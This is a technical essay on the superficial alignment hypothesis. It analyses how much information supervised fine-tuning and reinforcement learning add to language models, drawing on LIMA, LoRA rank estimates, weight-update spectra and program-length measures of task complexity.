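To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model on sets of 2,000 examples and used ChatGPT as the grader. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's more uniform ones. Adding examples without adding variety brought rapidly diminishing returns.

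The LIMA paper presents these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats and styles to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Adding only 30 hand-written dialogues greatly improved LIMA's ability to hold a conversation, which fits this idea well. But judges' preferences between answers are only indirect evidence about knowledge or reasoning, so the study supports the claim that alignment teaches style better than the claim that abilities come from pretraining.

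### How much rank the data would need

Thinking Machines Lab describes post-training data as typically a megabit to a gigabit. For Llama-3.1-8B, each unit of adapter rank adds about 3 million parameters, which could store about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. At 1 bit per token, a gigabit of data would need a rank of about 170.

One documented run may have been larger. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on nearly 100,000 worked solutions from DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. They capped each example at 20,480 tokens, so the set has at most 2 billion tokens. The table compares it with smaller sets and a hypothetical larger one, assuming the same 8-billion-parameter model for each.

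| Training data | Tokens | Estimated bits | Rank that would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 750,000 | 750,000 | 1 |
| Altaf's 10,000 Alpaca examples | 1.75 million | 1.75 million | 1 |
| Biderman's code instructions | 73 million | 73 million | 13 |
| Biderman's mathematics instructions | 103 million | 103 million | 18 |
| DeepMath solutions | At most 2 billion | At most 2 billion | At most 340 |
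| Imaginary set | 10 billion | 10 billion | 1,700 |

LIMA would use only an eighth of a rank-1 adapter's capacity. The 65-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues used has larger matrices, so a rank-1 adapter for it would have even more spare capacity. At the other end of the table, an adapter of rank 1,700 has about 5 billion parameters, more than half as many as the model itself, so LoRA no longer saves much.

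The ranks are only rough guides, because the estimate behind them assumes word-for-word memorisation and was still too low for the code instructions on Llama 2.

### A small dataset can produce a high-rank update

Zhou and colleagues examined LIMA's answers but did not measure the rank of its weight update. The nearest evidence comes from Altaf's instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 Alpaca examples. A rank-1 adapter on that model has about 550,000 parameters, so rank 2 would be enough to store the data. Yet full fine-tuning produced an update whose energy rank was 54% of the maximum.

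LIMA's update probably has a high energy rank too. The model had processed between 3.8 and 7.5 million tokens, counting repeats, when Zhou and colleagues selected it, compared with about 5.2 million in Altaf's run. It took far fewer steps than Altaf's 1,840, but energy rank did not depend much on the number of steps in Altaf's experiments. Energy rank was also about 54% after 680 steps on code and after 570 steps of preference optimisation. The batch size does not force a low rank either, because a LIMA batch has about 24,000 tokens, roughly three times the width of LLaMA 65B's matrices. Still, this is an extrapolation to a model more than a hundred times as large.

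A high-rank update can contain very little information. Anyone with LLaMA 65B, LIMA's examples, the training code and its random seed could in principle repeat the run and get the same weights. At 1 bit per token, the examples compress to about 94 kilobytes. Those 94 kilobytes and a short script would therefore fully describe the update to someone who already had the original model, even if the update had full rank.

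A rank-1 adapter couldn't copy such an update, although it has more than enough parameters to store LIMA's text. Training would have to find a different, rank-1 update that works equally well, and LIMA's small size alone doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The same distinction affects methods that compress finished updates. BitDelta reduces an update to about 1 bit per weight. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that this size greatly overstates the information that fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, the compressed update would take about 3 billion bits, while their largest fine-tuning dataset contains only about 30 million.

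### How much reinforcement learning can teach

Reinforcement learning often follows SFT, and by one argument it needs even less capacity. After each answer, a basic policy-gradient method changes the weights by an amount proportional to

G = A × ∇ log p(answer)

The gradient ∇ log p(answer) points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. The advantage A is the answer's score minus the group's average, as in GRPO. The model's own answer determines the direction, so the only new information about what the grader rewards is the single number A.

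The entropy of A therefore limits how much the model can learn about the grader from one answer. If the score is either right or wrong, the limit peaks at 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It is about 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and zero if the model never succeeds. In SFT, by contrast, the model gets information from every token of an example answer.

Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 answers per problem. Each answer's score provides at most one bit, so the training data provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has almost ten times as many parameters. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on both MATH and GSM8K, within the noise of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million answers, which provide at most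 5.3 million bits by the same arithmetic. The lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results too.

Longer tasks provide even less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take more than a million output tokens and end in a pass or fail. Training on them gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that SFT on the same answers doesn't learn many orders of magnitude faster than RL, even though the difference in bits suggests it should. Most of the information in an example answer may be irrelevant to solving the task.

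The limit also applies only to what the model learns about the grader. Training can fix a rewarded answer more firmly in the model, including details unrelated to the reward. Tan and colleagues also ran their three-digit addition test with GRPO. It reached about the same accuracy as SFT, but its adapter stored about 57 bits specific to its training examples, compared with 193 for SFT. GRPO could store these answers because the model already produced them often and received a reward each time.

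GRPO failed when the model had to discover an arbitrary fact. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in the training data, and SFT stored 92% of their information while GRPO stored none. For codes that appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed each one correctly at most ten times in 1,536 attempts. The one-bit argument describes this situation well, because there is almost nothing to reinforce without correct guesses.

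### What the later stages change

The stages after SFT usually add little to the total update. Altaf found that SFT changed OLMo 2 1B's weights by 9.8% of their size, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, Qi and colleagues measured 24.8% for SFT and 0.2% for the later stages combined.

A small update can still have a large effect. Reinforcement learning updates are smaller than SFT updates partly because developers often use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues, for example, used a rate one-tenth of their SFT rate.

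The later updates also mostly point in new directions. Qi and colleagues compared twelve of them with the SFT updates before them, after removing the part that only strengthens or weakens existing directions. Six pointed slightly against the SFT update, three slightly along it, and three were no more aligned with it than expected by chance. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than extend the changes SFT made, and it sometimes partly reverses them.

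Cai and colleagues tested how many directions the different methods need. They kept only the strongest directions of each update, rescaled them to the update's original size and added the result to the base model. The table shows the resulting accuracy on 500 MATH problems as a share of the fully trained model's. The reinforcement-learning method is DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Directions kept | SFT | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
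|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest one | 2.5% | 62.3% | 100% |
| Strongest 1% | 3.0% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Strongest 10% | 4.0% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Strongest 50% | 12.3% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Strongest 90% | 46.8% | 93.3% | 100% |

For reinforcement learning, one direction per matrix was enough to recover most of the improvement. Mathematics is an easy test of this because the base models already solve many of the problems, but Cai and colleagues found the same in a simple poker game that their starting model played badly. A 4-billion-parameter model won 3% of its games after a twentieth of the training and 65% at the end. When they kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's final update, it won 62%.

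Rescaling makes the upper rows of the SFT column hard to interpret, although the column seems to show that a model trained on 100,000 examples needs nearly all of its directions. The strongest direction accounted for 7.7% of the size of the SFT update, so restoring the full size multiplied that direction by about 13, which could easily damage a model.

Rescaling can't explain the last row, because removing the weakest tenth of the directions barely changes the update's size, yet accuracy fell by more than half, to at most 47% of the problems. The same base model solved 62% after only 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, so the reduced SFT model was probably worse than the model SFT started from. The drop may be due more to general damage to the model than to losing what it learned in SFT. In Altaf's experiment on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, removing the weakest sixth of the directions made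 no measurable difference.

### Can the weights show that alignment is superficial?

If alignment only adjusts style, we might expect it to leave the structure of the weight matrices almost unchanged. *Timber*, a 2025 paper by Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, presented evidence for this. According to Altaf, they measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices in Llama and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, found that it stayed at about 85% of the maximum, and concluded that post-training is superficial.

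The measurement is reproducible. Altaf repeated it on two of the Qwen3 models and found changes of 0.13% and 0.06%. Qi and colleagues found similar stability across 29 training stages in eight model families. The cosine similarity between the full lists of singular values before and after each stage was always above 0.9999, even when the stage turned a base model into a capable reasoner.

Altaf's objection is that almost any update of this size would leave the effective rank unchanged. To test this, Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix:

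| Model | Change in effective rank | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 59.5% |
| Base model with real update | 0.13% | 64.5% |
| Base model with random update | 0.50% | 4.1% |

The random update ruined the model but changed its effective rank by only half a percent, so a small change in effective rank can't show that an update is superficial. Still, across seven pairs of models, the real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones did, so post-training preserves the singular values better than chance. Altaf concludes only that this measurement can't determine whether alignment is deep or superficial.

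*Timber* also proposed weakening the directions beyond the update's effective rank, and reported that this raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 23.7% to 28.8%. If weakening those directions improved a model, that would suggest they contain little of value. Altaf found a change of less than one point, though a gain of one to three points remains possible.

Qi and colleagues investigated which part of an update improves the model. They described each update using the original matrix's input and output directions. One part of the update changes the strengths of the existing input-output pairs. The rest connects inputs to different outputs or adds directions that the matrix had not used. In 24 of 25 cases where training had improved the model, removing the changes in strength lowered the average score on five mathematics tests by at most 4.3 points.

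A model can change its behaviour while its singular values stay the same because a matrix can connect the same patterns in a new way without making any of them stronger or weaker. Supporters of the superficial view can reasonably point out that the patterns come from pretraining. The experiment is less decisive than it sounds, though, because the changes in strength were usually a very small part of the update, and removing an equally small random part also had little effect.

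The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from the answers of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Without the changes in strength, its score fell by 20.3 points. It repeatedly reversed its reasoning without reaching an answer, and wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per response, up from 46. Learning from a much stronger model may therefore require changes that ordinary post-training doesn't.

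### The case from short programs

The strongest recent case for the superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't depend on rank at all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how much information someone would have to add to a pretrained model to make it good at a task. They define the complexity of a task as

C(task at score δ, given the model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

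The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, many tasks need only a short program instead of a very long one.

Nobody can calculate the shortest program for a task, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the task's complexity. The paper therefore builds three kinds of program and records the length and score of each. The first contains a compressed prompt. The second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The third contains a trained adapter.

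Some of the limits are extremely low. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised OLMo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A short paragraph of plain text is about that long, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability must already have been in the pretrained model.

Instruction following needed larger programs. The test was IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, for example about length or format. All three models scored best with programs slightly larger than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. By the storage estimate used for LIMA, a rank-2 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could hold that much. But IFEval covers only instructions that a computer can check, and following those is a small part of what makes a good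 assistant.

SmolLM3's score on GSM8K, however, kept improving until the program reached 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. The model's 3 billion weights take up about that much space at 16 bits each, so the best program may simply have contained the complete fine-tuned model. If so, the true complexity could be far lower, because a program could instead store the training data, at most about 30 million bits, and repeat the fine-tuning.

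### The case from continued improvement

A different objection from critics is that a few examples should be enough to bring out an ability fully if the model already has it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Nathan Lambert (2025), who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. Altaf also cites Raghavendra and colleagues as evidence that reasoning continues to benefit from more post-training data. This continued improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment only selects a style.

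The program-length experiments give some support to the critics. The best scores Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach from SmolLM3's pretrained version were 58.4% on GSM8K and 49.6% on IFEval, compared with 82.8% and 70.5% from the post-trained version. None of their programs for the pretrained model, even the very long ones, matched the results of full post-training. However, the post-training data included the training sets for both tests, which may explain part of the gain.

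They interpret the same comparison as support for the hypothesis. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved scores further, whereas the pretrained models needed millions of bits or more to reach their best scores. They think post-training mainly makes abilities from pretraining easier to reach. The post-trained models' higher best scores suggest that post-training also does more than this, unless the pretrained models already had the additional ability and the programs failed to bring it out.

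Another objection is specific to reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as the knowledge a model shows when only its output layer is trained, and found that this was not enough for tasks such as GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 3 7B and found that other programs were shorter and more accurate. The failure of output-layer training therefore reflects the limits of that method more than how much a model needs to learn.

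Much of the remaining disagreement is about how well a model has to perform before one can say it already had the ability. OLMo 3 32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of about 545 bytes. A program of about 150 kilobytes, almost 280 times as long, raised the score to 78.4%, and even the largest programs did not improve substantially on that. Supporters can emphasise that such a short program was enough to reach 72%, while critics can emphasise how much longer it had to be to gain about six more points. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for program length or score. Their version of the hypothesis is therefore compatible with continued improvement from more data, but it does not specify when alignment would stop being superficial.
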